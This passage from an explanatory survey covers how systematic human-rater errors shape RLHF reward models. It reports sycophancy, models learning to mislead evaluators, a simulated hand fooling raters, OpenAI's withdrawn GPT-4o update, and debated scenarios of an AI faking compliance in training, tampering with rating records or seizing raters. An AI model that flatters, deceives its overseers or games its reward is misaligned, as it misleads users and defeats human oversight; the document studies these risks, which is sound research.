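| Harmlessness | −0.85 | +2.09 |
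| Eloquence | +1.40 | +0.81 |

Under the standard formula for preferences, an advantage of 0.81 points means that the model predicts people will choose the more eloquent of two otherwise equal replies about 69 percent of the time. The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's raters caused this preference, although it looks like a rater's taste and the developers had not set out to reward eloquence. Training on Anthropic's ratings reduced the weight on eloquence. The preference may have come from the earlier datasets, one of which was synthetic, or from the underlying language model.

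The reward model also disagreed with the human choice on 26 percent of the pairs, down from 43 percent before. Some of this disagreement may be correct, because a model that has learned the right rule will disagree with the labels where the rater slipped, as in the earlier example of 100 random slips. GPT-4's labels give some support to this reading. They matched the human choice on 86 percent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with the human, but on only 34 percent of those where both disagreed. Revel and colleagues think that ambiguous or noisy pairs explain part of the disagreement. GPT-4 and the reward model might also share preferences that people don't have, which GPT-4's labels can't rule out.

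Other studies found a preference for length. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a reward model learned from people's votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer answers of lower quality. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* claims more generally that learned reward functions often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It names unreliable raters as a major reason.

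The most direct evidence on raters' preference for agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In Anthropic's preference data, whether a reply matched the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with a good explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45 percent of the time.

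The raters' preference for sycophancy therefore also appears in the reward model's scores. Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained a language model on those scores. However, the language model was already sycophantic before this training, so text from the internet or from earlier training must also have contributed. The study doesn't show how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from the raters.

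### Training on human approval

Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained for approval with reinforcement learning. They used tasks for which they knew the correct answers.

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. People working without time limits had established the correct answer. One version of the model was trained on scores from a reward model built for this task, which imitated people's judgements of such arguments. Another was trained on scores from a general reward model, based on the choices visitors to a public website made between chatbots.

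In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote code. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a substitute. In a pilot, they had seen that people mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, out of an average of 34. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's.

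They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. They earned more for correct decisions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
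|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. Wen and colleagues measured the share of wrong outputs that people accepted using only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. The increase in that share therefore means that the models' mistakes had become harder to spot. In the reading task, the arguments became more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. In the programming task, the code became harder to read, and some wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

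An error rate of 58.5 percent on a question with two answers is worse than random guessing. The three-minute time limit probably contributed a lot to this. Reading a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,750 words) in that time would require a speed of about 1,250 words per minute, so the evaluators often had to rely on the argument alone.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward for correct outputs. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

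Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, question where the flaw came from. They found that the code for the reading task cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model being trained usually could not have worked out the answer. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. In the critics' reruns, the trained models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, regardless of the question.

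Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason step by step. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, although it did not fall during training as it had in the original set-up. The missing text therefore mattered a great deal, but the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning also made a difference.

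Wen and colleagues reply that many developers shorten texts in training. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. The critics point out that the paper doesn't mention either choice, and that the people whose judgements trained this reward model had more information than it did.

The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original result that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands for those models, but it is less clear what it shows about ordinary raters. In the reading task, much of the problem may have come from information the reward model didn't have access to, even if the human ratings were good. In the programming task, the training used no human ratings, only a program designed to imitate careless ones.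 The experiment therefore shows that training on a labeller who can't check the answers can produce more convincing mistakes, but not that typical rater errors are enough to do so.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chandna and colleagues accept that a model can learn to please people at the expense of the truth. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, but that the feedback came from users rather than hired raters. Users rate answers for their own reasons and have no instructions to follow.

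The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says users can favour agreeable answers, and believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

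Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model. The trial could not have given much warning because, like the thumbs-up data, it measured what users liked. Testing a model on held-out labels has a similar weakness when the same labeller wrote the training labels, because both sets contain that labeller's mistakes.

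OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the earlier findings about raters, but it's an inference. The company calls it an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe an experiment that removed the user feedback but kept the other changes. Without one, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the users' ratings.

### Which remedies reduce systematic error

Averaging more raters' scores or taking a majority vote reduces only the errors the raters don't share. If each rater's own error has a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging 25 independent raters reduces it to 0.2 points. But if all of them score long answers half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high. A model may then learn this bias more easily because there is less random error in the labels.

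Experts can correct the systematic errors that come from missing knowledge. In Northcutt and colleagues' check on ImageNet, experts looked up unfamiliar objects and spent 67 seconds on each image, while crowd workers spent 5. The two groups found errors at similar rates on the same flagged images, 41 and 42 percent. But experts rejected both the original label and the model's suggestion in 10.6 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent for crowd workers, who seem to have accepted the suggestion too readily. Expertise doesn't eliminate slips, however, and it can't make a vague question clear. Specialists wrote the FrontierMath problems and still made slips, and Hardy's certified raters disagreed about most lessons.

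Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, offers ways to adjust for differences between raters. The model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use comes from educational testing, where some examiners mark more harshly than others. It predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

Here *θ* is the quality of the summary, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, *ρ* is the rater's severity and *τ*ₖ is the rater's own threshold for that score. If an average rater is equally likely to give a 6 or a 5, a rater whose severity is 1 higher will give the 6 only 27 percent of the time when choosing between the two. The thresholds also help identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale. The method can separate a harsh rater from a bad summary only if the raters' work overlaps.

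Severity matters most when raters don't all score the same things. One harsh rater adds random error if every rater scores a random mix of summaries, but systematic error if that rater scores mostly one model's summaries, because that model then looks worse than it is. In OpenAI's data, a severe rater who kept to the middle of the scale had scored one of the models trained on human feedback. Adjusting the scores for differences between raters moved two such models above both the previous top-ranked model and the summaries written by people.

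Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present this as a proof of concept. They had to fit the model separately for each source of summaries because a single model for all sources didn't work, which makes comparisons between sources less reliable.

Severity is relative to the other raters, so the adjustment can't detect a bias they all share, for the same reason Li and Cai gave for numerical labels. If all the raters give longer summaries an extra point, the model will treat longer summaries as better.

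Hardy uses a related method that estimates each rater's bias and consistency. It can also test for a suspected bias by estimating a rater's severity separately for Black and white teachers. Ratings by GPT models showed an average bias against Black teachers of 0.62 on a standardized scale. The method could find this systematic error only because Hardy chose in advance to test for race and had other raters to compare with. Hardy warns that if the human raters shared a bias on average, models trained on their ratings would have it too.

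Another approach is to trust raters less on questions where they are likely to be wrong. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* builds this into the formula for preferences, and reports that the resulting reward models give more weight to factuality. One simple way is to multiply the difference between the two answers' scores by a reliability *β*. With a difference of 2 points, lowering *β* from 1 to 0.25 cuts the chance that the rater picks the better answer from 88 to 62 percent. The less reliable rater's choice then counts as weaker evidence in training. This can reduce a systematic error if the developer knows which questions cause it and has better ratings on others. But as long as *β* is positive, the reward model will still learn the wrong preference wherever raters usually choose the wrong answer.

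An AI assistant can find errors that people miss, provided it doesn't make the same errors. In Northcutt and colleagues' check on ImageNet, images the model had flagged were 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as those it hadn't, so flagging made good use of the reviewers' time. In the FrontierMath review, AI assistance led to the correction of errors that earlier checks had missed.

Hardy estimated how reliable lesson ratings would be if a school combined a human observer with different models. For one aspect of teaching, an observer combined with the models trained on lesson ratings could be as reliable after two lessons as two people observing five lessons each. Adding the GPT models made the ratings less reliable. Hardy calculated these estimates from existing scores rather than from trials in schools. They measure how consistent the ratings are, and a model that repeated the raters'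 shared biases could make the ratings more consistent without making them more accurate.

It's also unclear how well assistance works on answers that have become convincing through training. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of AI-written critiques, tests and debates have not tried them on subtle, misleading errors. They tested a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs that its output is wrong. An earlier version had spotted faulty code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. But the detector did little better than chance on the models in their own study, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

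## The argument that a faithful learner learns the rater

A model that predicts human ratings perfectly also predicts the ratings people get wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built an argument on this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Item 20 of the list is about human feedback. It has four premises:

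1. Human raters make systematic errors, regular enough to describe briefly.
2. The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too.
3. A system that maximizes predicted ratings finds the cases that raters wrongly score highly.
4. If the system is capable enough, the result kills the raters.

Yudkowsky argues in item 16 that training wouldn't produce a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized what people reward, because training hard on an exact objective doesn't make a system pursue that objective in new situations. In item 20 he adds that such a system would still be fatal if training did produce it.

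Two dialogues examine the argument. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre says he doesn't understand item 20, and John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems pursue what people intend, defends a version of it. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), by Zack M. Davis, is a short play in which the hopeful Simplicia questions the pessimist Doomimir. Wentworth and Davis continued the debate in the comments, where Wentworth wrote Doomimir's lines.

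### How far off the ratings are

There is strong evidence that raters make systematic errors, such as tending to approve confident, long and agreeable answers. People disagree about how much these errors matter. Tyre expected a reward model with predictable errors to lose some value wherever it was wrong, and saw no reason for that loss to be catastrophic.

Wentworth answered that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are slightly off everywhere. He thinks human ratings are very far off in some regions. A reward model can be approximate without doing much harm, as long as it is approximately right everywhere.

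A short calculation supports this. Suppose each output has a true value and a rating, and the two never differ by more than *δ*. If a system picks the highest-rated output, the true value of its choice is at most 2*δ* below that of the best output available. The loss is largest when the chosen output is rated *δ* too high and the best output is rated *δ* too low. With errors of up to half a point on a ten-point scale, the loss is at most one point, whether the system chooses among ten outputs or a billion. If the ratings are nine points too high for some small class of outputs, that limit no longer holds, however accurate the other ratings are. Wentworth mentions, as an exception, that large errors can be harmless among outputs that are bad and have low ratings, since a system looking for high ratings won't choose them.

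Tyre doubted that the problem arises only in unusual situations. At 20, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day and ended up choosing lighter books. He saw this as an ordinary case of an imperfect measure. The example fits Wentworth's description, since page counts badly overrate light books, but such books are familiar and easy to find. Tyre also pointed out that errors about situations that never arise do no harm. But he accepted that nobody can predict which situations a powerful AI will create, so in practice the ratings need to be roughly right everywhere.

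Wentworth's evidence for large errors comes from how people judge their own lives. Queues took up 95 percent of a day he spent at a theme park but only about 30 percent of his memory of it. He recalls research in which people underestimated how much a long commute would affect their happiness and overestimated the lasting effect of a crippling injury. A reader of the dialogue added an example of people giving answers that sound good. The reader expects most people to say there is no limit to what we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia, and an AI that took this literally would spend everything on saving that child.

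These examples make it plausible that ratings can be badly wrong about what people want, but they don't show how often raters would give top marks to something disastrous.

### What the best predictor of ratings learns

The premise about prediction follows from how fitting works, provided the model has enough data and can recognise the cases where raters go wrong. Davis's Simplicia objects that neural networks tolerate enormous amounts of label noise, as in the digit experiments by Rolnick and colleagues. She asks why biased ratings shouldn't cause a small drop in performance "rather than … death". But those networks did well only while the correct label was the most common one, which it isn't when most raters make the same mistake. Wentworth noted in the comments that accuracy fell from nearly 90 percent to about 50 percent when the most common wrong label became as common as the right one.

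Another commenter replied that relabelling a fifth of the 1s as 7s is also a regular, easily described error, yet it hardly hurts accuracy. Wentworth attributed this to researchers scoring only the network's top answer. A network that learned the error exactly would, when shown a 1, give "7" a probability of 20 percent and still answer "1". The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that networks ignore systematic errors.

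Theory about noisy preferences has a similar gap. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives guarantees for training on preferences that include annotators' mistakes and ambiguous comparisons. In one of its models of noise, people choose at random, with odds that depend on how much better one answer is. A rater who reliably picks the worse answer doesn't fit that model. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, define a much stricter standard, which requires a truly robust method to produce identical model parameters even with severe label noise. No method that uses only the ratings could meet it for every systematic error, because the same ratings can be consistent with two different truths about which answers are better.

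### Predicting the person or judging as the person does

A model can match the ratings in its training data without containing any description of the raters. In a 2015 essay, "Two Kinds of Generalization", Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, distinguished two possible results of training a system on people's labels for videos. One is a system that predicts what a person would say, and the other is a system that connects videos with descriptions roughly as a person's brain does.

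A system that predicts people's labels and a system that judges videos as people do would label ordinary videos alike. They could differ on a video that shows only a written offer to pay the viewer $100 for labelling it an apple. The first system may label it "apple" because some people would take the money, while the second would find no apple in it. A powerful search that used the first system to find the video most likely to get the label "apple" would turn up bribes and threats.

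Christiano thought the outcome might depend on what kind of simplicity training favours. A search for the shortest program would tend to find the system that predicts people, while a search for a small circuit would tend to find the one that judges as they do. One explanation is that a short program can run long enough to simulate a person, but a small circuit must reach its answer in a few steps.

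A system that judges as people do will share some of their errors. If a labeller believes anything confidently worded, the system will make the same mistake. But it avoids a further class of errors, in which an output gets a high rating by influencing the rater. So a faithful learner might copy the rater's judgement without ever trying to manipulate the rater.

Davis thinks current language models are closer to judging as people do. When he asked GPT-4 how a system might get good ratings, "Offering Incentives for Mislabeling" was seventh on its list of eight ideas, but the model doesn't bribe people. He argues that it can describe bribery because people write about it on the internet, which is different from trying to maximize its ratings. Wentworth replied that bribes and threats are poor ways for a chatbot to get high ratings, because raters know it can't pay or hurt them. Repeating a falsehood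 that raters believe works better, as does inventing detailed citations when nobody has time to check them. We therefore can't infer from a lack of bribes whether a model judges as people do or tries to maximize its ratings.

Reward models can also learn something that fits neither description. In tests with 69 deliberate changes between the training and test examples, reward models favoured answers that sounded like typical internet text, and didn't learn by default to judge whether an answer followed its instructions.

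*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* discusses how to find out which kind of generalization occurs. One view it discusses is that we can be more hopeful about a model's reports than about its decisions. A model that has learned to describe its internal representations in plain language might do so accurately in new cases, and people could use those reports to supervise decisions they can't judge directly. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* proposes a way to avoid relying on the model happening to generalize well. It would use machine learning only on questions like those in the training data, and copy the way people extend what they know to harder questions. The paper presents this as a research proposal with serious open questions, not as a finished algorithm.

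### Why choosing the top rating magnifies errors

Suppose one output in ten is wrong, but raters score every wrong output above every right one. If a system gives its first output, it is wrong 10 percent of the time. Now suppose it writes *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating. The result is right only if all *n* outputs are right, so the chance of a wrong one is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that the top-rated one is wrong |
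|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Choosing the top-rated output turns an uncommon mistake into the usual result, even though neither the raters nor the system that writes the outputs has changed. If wrong outputs had the same spread of ratings as right ones, the top-rated output would be wrong 10 percent of the time for any *n*. If wrong outputs had lower ratings, choosing among more outputs would help. The premise that maximizing ratings finds the errors therefore holds only if the raters' errors put some wrong outputs at the very top of the scale.

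A commenter on Wentworth and Tyre's dialogue, who had proved theorems on this with Drake Thomas, stated the condition more precisely. The rating is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, choosing outputs with higher ratings keeps raising the true value. This can also happen when *V* and *X* are independent and very large values of both are rare. For example, if both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected true value is half the rating, so an output rated 6 has an expected true value of 3. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the highest ratings come almost entirely from error.

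Another commenter objected to treating the error as independent. In the cases that worry Wentworth, the rating and the true value agree on familiar outputs but are almost unrelated elsewhere. The commenter who proposed the formula conceded that independence is an extremely strong assumption, but thought the formula still made sense when ratings leave out part of what matters or include ways to trick the overseer. Hard selection on flawed ratings can therefore be harmless or ruinous, and the average error rate isn't enough to predict the outcome.

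Reinforcement learning selects too, over many rounds. Tyre describes how raters discourage the misleading answers they catch and reinforce the ones they miss, so the model's accidental misrepresentations could gradually become skilled deception. He considers having people rate a fixed collection of outcomes in advance, so that the model can't adapt to the raters. But the reward model trained on those ratings would take the raters' place, and the next model could exploit its errors instead.

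### The robot hand and the inverted U

In 2017, Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They showed people clips of its movements, fitted a reward model to the people's choices and adjusted the hand's controller to score well on it. The controller learned to place the hand between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. So ratings can reward an error long before a system can plan to deceive anyone.

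Davis argues, again through Simplicia, that this is a poor guide to language models. The controller learned everything from the ratings, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities, and its human concepts, from predicting text before any rater is involved. RLHF then makes a comparatively small adjustment. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving far from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

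Davis's main evidence for the penalty comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 trained language models to write summaries, using penalties of different sizes. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some of the over-trained summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". To Davis, the results suggest that a penalty can limit this kind of failure, and that researchers can study the failure while models are still weak. He also suspects that a reward model with more than 1.3 billion parameters would not have given such odd phrases high scores.

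Wentworth objected that this experiment couldn't detect the errors at issue in item 20, because human preferences were both the source of the training labels and the final test. The inverted U shows where the reward model mispredicted those preferences, but if people preferred a misleading summary, that summary would count as a success.

How much protection a penalty gives depends on how common the error was to begin with. If *β* is the strength of the penalty and *r* the reward for an output, the best trade-off multiplies the original model's probability for that output by exp(*r*/*β*), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Take the wrong outputs from the table, which are 10 percent of what the original model writes, and suppose their reward is one point higher than that of right ones:

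| Strength of penalty, *β* | Share of wrong outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

Now suppose that the original model would offer a bribe once in a billion outputs, and that bribes also earn one extra point. Even at a *β* of 0.1, when right answers are the only alternative, the trained model would offer a bribe only about once in 45,000 outputs. The penalty suppresses behaviour that was very rare before training, but a weak penalty does little against mistakes that were already common. Another comment in Doomimir's voice made the related point that threats and promises are common in internet text, so staying close to the original model doesn't rule them out.

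It is also uncertain whether more capable models exploit raters more. Wentworth said he had heard from people who work on RLHF that they do. Davis cited a 2022 study in which Gao and colleagues reported that the size of the model being trained made little difference to how it over-optimized a reward model. But that result concerns the reward model's errors, not those of the people the reward model imitates. Wen and colleagues came closer to testing the raters' own errors by comparing people's approval with known answers.

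### Whether training produces a system that maximizes ratings

A system can exploit an error that training happened to reward without aiming for high ratings in general. Wentworth emphasises that item 20 is compatible with a good outcome, in which you train an AI on labelled examples of happy people, ask it for more, and it works. Item 20 is about what would happen if the AI did optimize hard for the labels, which is a separate question from whether training would make it do so.

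Wentworth thinks an AI trained on people's ratings of their happiness will probably learn to plan for high ratings. He expects an advanced AI to form a concept of happiness much like ours, even without labels, because the concept is useful for understanding people. But the AI need not make happiness its goal. Whenever happiness and ratings differ in training, planning for high ratings earns more reward than planning for happiness, so training favours planning for ratings. If training did make happiness the goal, he thinks the result might be all right. By Wentworth's account, Yudkowsky expects the AI to end up with some alien goal that is neither happiness nor high ratings.

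Tyre wondered whether an AI could learn his concept of happiness well enough from a trillion situations that he would call happy, such as picnics and reading on a rainy day, along with unhappy ones, such as a camping trip that someone hated. The AI's concept wouldn't match his exactly, but his own is imprecise anyway. The AI would only need to draw the boundaries correctly where they mattered. For instance, he wouldn't mind if it counted happy digital copies of people, but he would be horrified if it counted imitations that felt nothing.

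Wentworth answered with an example that uses an invented word. Alice says she wants a "flurgle", which might be a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale, and Bob hands her a petunia. Alice is unsure what she wants, but that doesn't mean any of the four will satisfy her. Tyre thought a trillion examples were more like a million rounds of twenty questions than like one undefined word.

Tyre had other doubts about the training. Raters reward answers that are good as well as answers that merely look good, so the AI should pick up some concern for what is good. Simple rules such as "don't hurt the humans" also seem easier to learn than a detailed picture of the rating process, so an AI might learn them first and keep them. Tyre also considered a scenario, which he called bizarre, in which an AI plays along with the raters to keep later training from changing its values, and then acts on a mixture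 of concern for people and a drive for high ratings.

Tyre saw a difficulty in his own position. The AI has to generalize from examples of stabbing and shooting to a rule about people's bodies, or it might treat a knife with a different wooden handle as a new case. But if it generalizes further, it may conclude that what all the examples have in common is the process that rated them. He was counting on the AI to stop at the rule about bodies, though he wasn't sure why it would.

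Wentworth replied that general intelligence depends mostly on modelling the world and searching for plans, so an AI trained far enough would have fewer fixed habits than people do. Tyre wasn't sure, because GPT-4 seemed fairly general and might still be a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. He also thought evolution gave some hope. It didn't make people care about leaving as many descendants as possible, but it did make them care about status, and that motive has carried over to careers no early human could have imagined. Tyre accepted Wentworth's argument about as far as he accepts any argument about superintelligence, and expected to be surprised.

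Davis uses experiments to raise similar doubts. A small network trained on some sums in clock arithmetic learned a method that also solved the rest. Many other functions would have fitted the training sums, so training can find the intended function even when most of those that fit are wrong. Doomimir objects that clock arithmetic has a single consistent solution and goodness doesn't. Simplicia replies that text and images are messy too, and models have learned to produce them well.

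They also argue about a program that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the coin was elsewhere, the program still went right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. Simplicia concludes that such failures make sense once you look at the training, and that developers can fix them. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure, which a developer would have to do if the first failure could be fatal.

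Davis later added that the reinforcement learning in RLHF makes a model's behaviour more like whatever earned rewards before, rather than making the model search for every possible way to earn them. A reader of Wentworth and Tyre's dialogue suspected that much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different systems. This reader thought the optimistic arguments made sense for a model trained like ChatGPT, but not for a future AI that finds new information for itself and acts on it.

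In the robot hand and summary examples, training rewarded particular errors. A system could learn to repeat those errors without planning for high ratings in new situations, so the examples don't settle the question.

### From wrong ratings to disaster

A wrong founding date is a minor error, even if raters give it the top rating. Maximizing ratings would be fatal only if some catastrophic course of action would score highly and the system could find it and carry it out.

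Wentworth describes three versions, which differ in what the AI has learned to pursue. If the goal is approval from a hypothetical person looking at snapshots of the world, the AI would perfect whatever appears in the snapshots and use everything else without constraint. If the goal is approval from the actual raters, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. If the goal is the record of their approval, it might take over the rating software and fill the database with thumbs-up entries.

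Tyre objected that raters would severely punish any such plan in training. Wentworth replied that this may not help if the AI understands how its training works. Suppose the AI's goal is to get high ratings from the real raters, and developers test it in a simulation where it could seize simulated raters. It doesn't, because the real raters, watching from outside, would give that a terrible score. Once it is out of the simulation and able to seize the real raters, the same goal leads it to do so, because nobody would be left to give the bad score. Wentworth adds that the AI needn't plan to deceive anyone in training for this to happen. It does need an accurate picture of the rating process, the ability to overpower people, and that goal, which Tyre doubts training would produce.

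Others consider milder outcomes more likely. *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* discusses an imaginary AI called Alex that could send its raters fake instructions to press "thumbs up", or edit the software that stores their scores. The appendix treats such tampering as more speculative than milder ways of playing to human biases, partly because people would see it as a more blatant violation. Davis expects some sycophancy from models trained on ratings, but finds it much less frightening than threats or bribes. He concedes that if a civilization left all its thinking to machines that hid problems, one of those problems could eventually destroy it.

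Wentworth's less dramatic cases lead towards the same danger. He compares them to leaded petrol, which worked well at first and did terrible harm later. Raters judge an answer as soon as they have read it, so they can't reward advice for how it turns out decades later. Developers can't correct these mistakes by trying again, because nobody notices them. He worries about what happens when such models give feedback to their far more capable successors.

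Of the four premises, the one about disaster has the least evidence, and nobody could safely test it in full. It also concerns more than ratings. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats inaccurate evaluation as one of several things that worsen a more basic problem, which is that developers have to ensure an AI would reject a catastrophic option without being able to test it by offering one.

### Raters who know as much as the model

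Near the end of their dialogue, Tyre asked whether the problem would go away if the raters knew everything. Wentworth said it more or less would, because in training, ratings would no longer differ from what people want. But if the two always matched, the training data couldn't determine whether the AI aimed at happy people or at ratings that indicate happy people, and the difference might show up later.

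Tyre then proposed a weaker condition, that the raters know everything the AI knows. Wentworth thought this might be enough to make the ratings safe, although an AI could still fail to think of some consequences. He added that developers who could read an AI's knowledge that well would have better options than training it on ratings.

On this view, the danger grows with the gap between what the model knows and what its raters can check. Item 20 is therefore a much weaker objection to training on labels that someone can verify by other means. Yudkowsky would reply that no such check exists for the question he cares about most, which is whether an output is aligned with what people want. He argues in item 18 of his list that this question has no reliable ground truth, because some outputs earn high scores by fooling or replacing the people who score them.

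## Strong students of weak labellers, and the errors they inherit

Labellers sometimes know less than the model that learns from them. Their labels then only need to show which concept they are about, because the model has already learned it. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a capable student trained on a less capable teacher's labels becomes more accurate than the teacher.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people could supervise models that know more than they do, using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

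### The experiment and its measure

Each experiment involved three models:

1. The teacher is a small pretrained model. It trains on correct labels for half of a dataset, then labels the other half.
2. The student is a much larger pretrained model, which trains on the teacher's labels.
3. The comparison student is another copy of the large model, which trains on correct labels.

All three then take a test with correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is

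(student − teacher) / (comparison student − teacher)

where each term is a model's score on the test. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

In one of the experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labelled 56.6 percent of the test photographs correctly. The students were simple classifiers fitted to the features of two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels.

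| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

For the first student, the calculation is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6), or 4.1/7.1. The second student was more accurate but recovered less of its gap, because it had more to gain from correct labels. The measure therefore shows how much a given student loses by training on weak labels, and does not rank students by accuracy.

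### Results on language, chess and preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The tasks came from 22 language datasets with yes/no labels, a set of chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, in which people had chosen between replies.

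| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student, often above 50% with better teachers | Rewarding the student's confidence, which raised 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size as extra teachers |
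| Preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training on the text of the replies first, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but none of the changes worked everywhere. On chess, students of very weak teachers sometimes did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles, so poor labels can suppress an ability a model already has.

The confidence method replaces the teacher's label with a weighted average of that label and the student's current answer, after rounding the student's answer to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives a true answer a 30 percent chance of being right, and the student gives it 90 percent. If the student's answer has a weight of 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Training on this target keeps the student close to 0.9, whereas training on the teacher's label would pull it towards 0.3. The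 method would also preserve the student's confident mistakes.

For chess, Burns and colleagues had a small model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on. The same method made little difference on the language tasks and none on the preference task.

The preference results should be interpreted differently from the others, because the "correct" labels were people's choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would also have learned those people's systematic errors. For example, if the raters favoured confident wording, a student that ignored the wording would score lower.

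EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiment with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) as the student and Qwen1.5 (half a billion) as the teacher. Four of the 25 datasets were too easy to be informative, and the student beat its teacher on the other 21. The confidence method did better than ordinary training on 16 of these 21, which could still be chance (*p* = 0.08 on one statistical test and 0.14 on another). Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from the method at roughly these model sizes.

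EleutherAI's other changes did not help consistently. They included training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers and removing labels that a simple classifier disagreed with. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but cautions that larger models may behave differently.

### Why a student doesn't copy every mistake

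A student minimises its training loss by copying its teacher perfectly. Burns and colleagues therefore note that a student with unlimited data should recover none of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student could achieve with correct labels. The student is more accurate than its labels only because it does not fit them perfectly.

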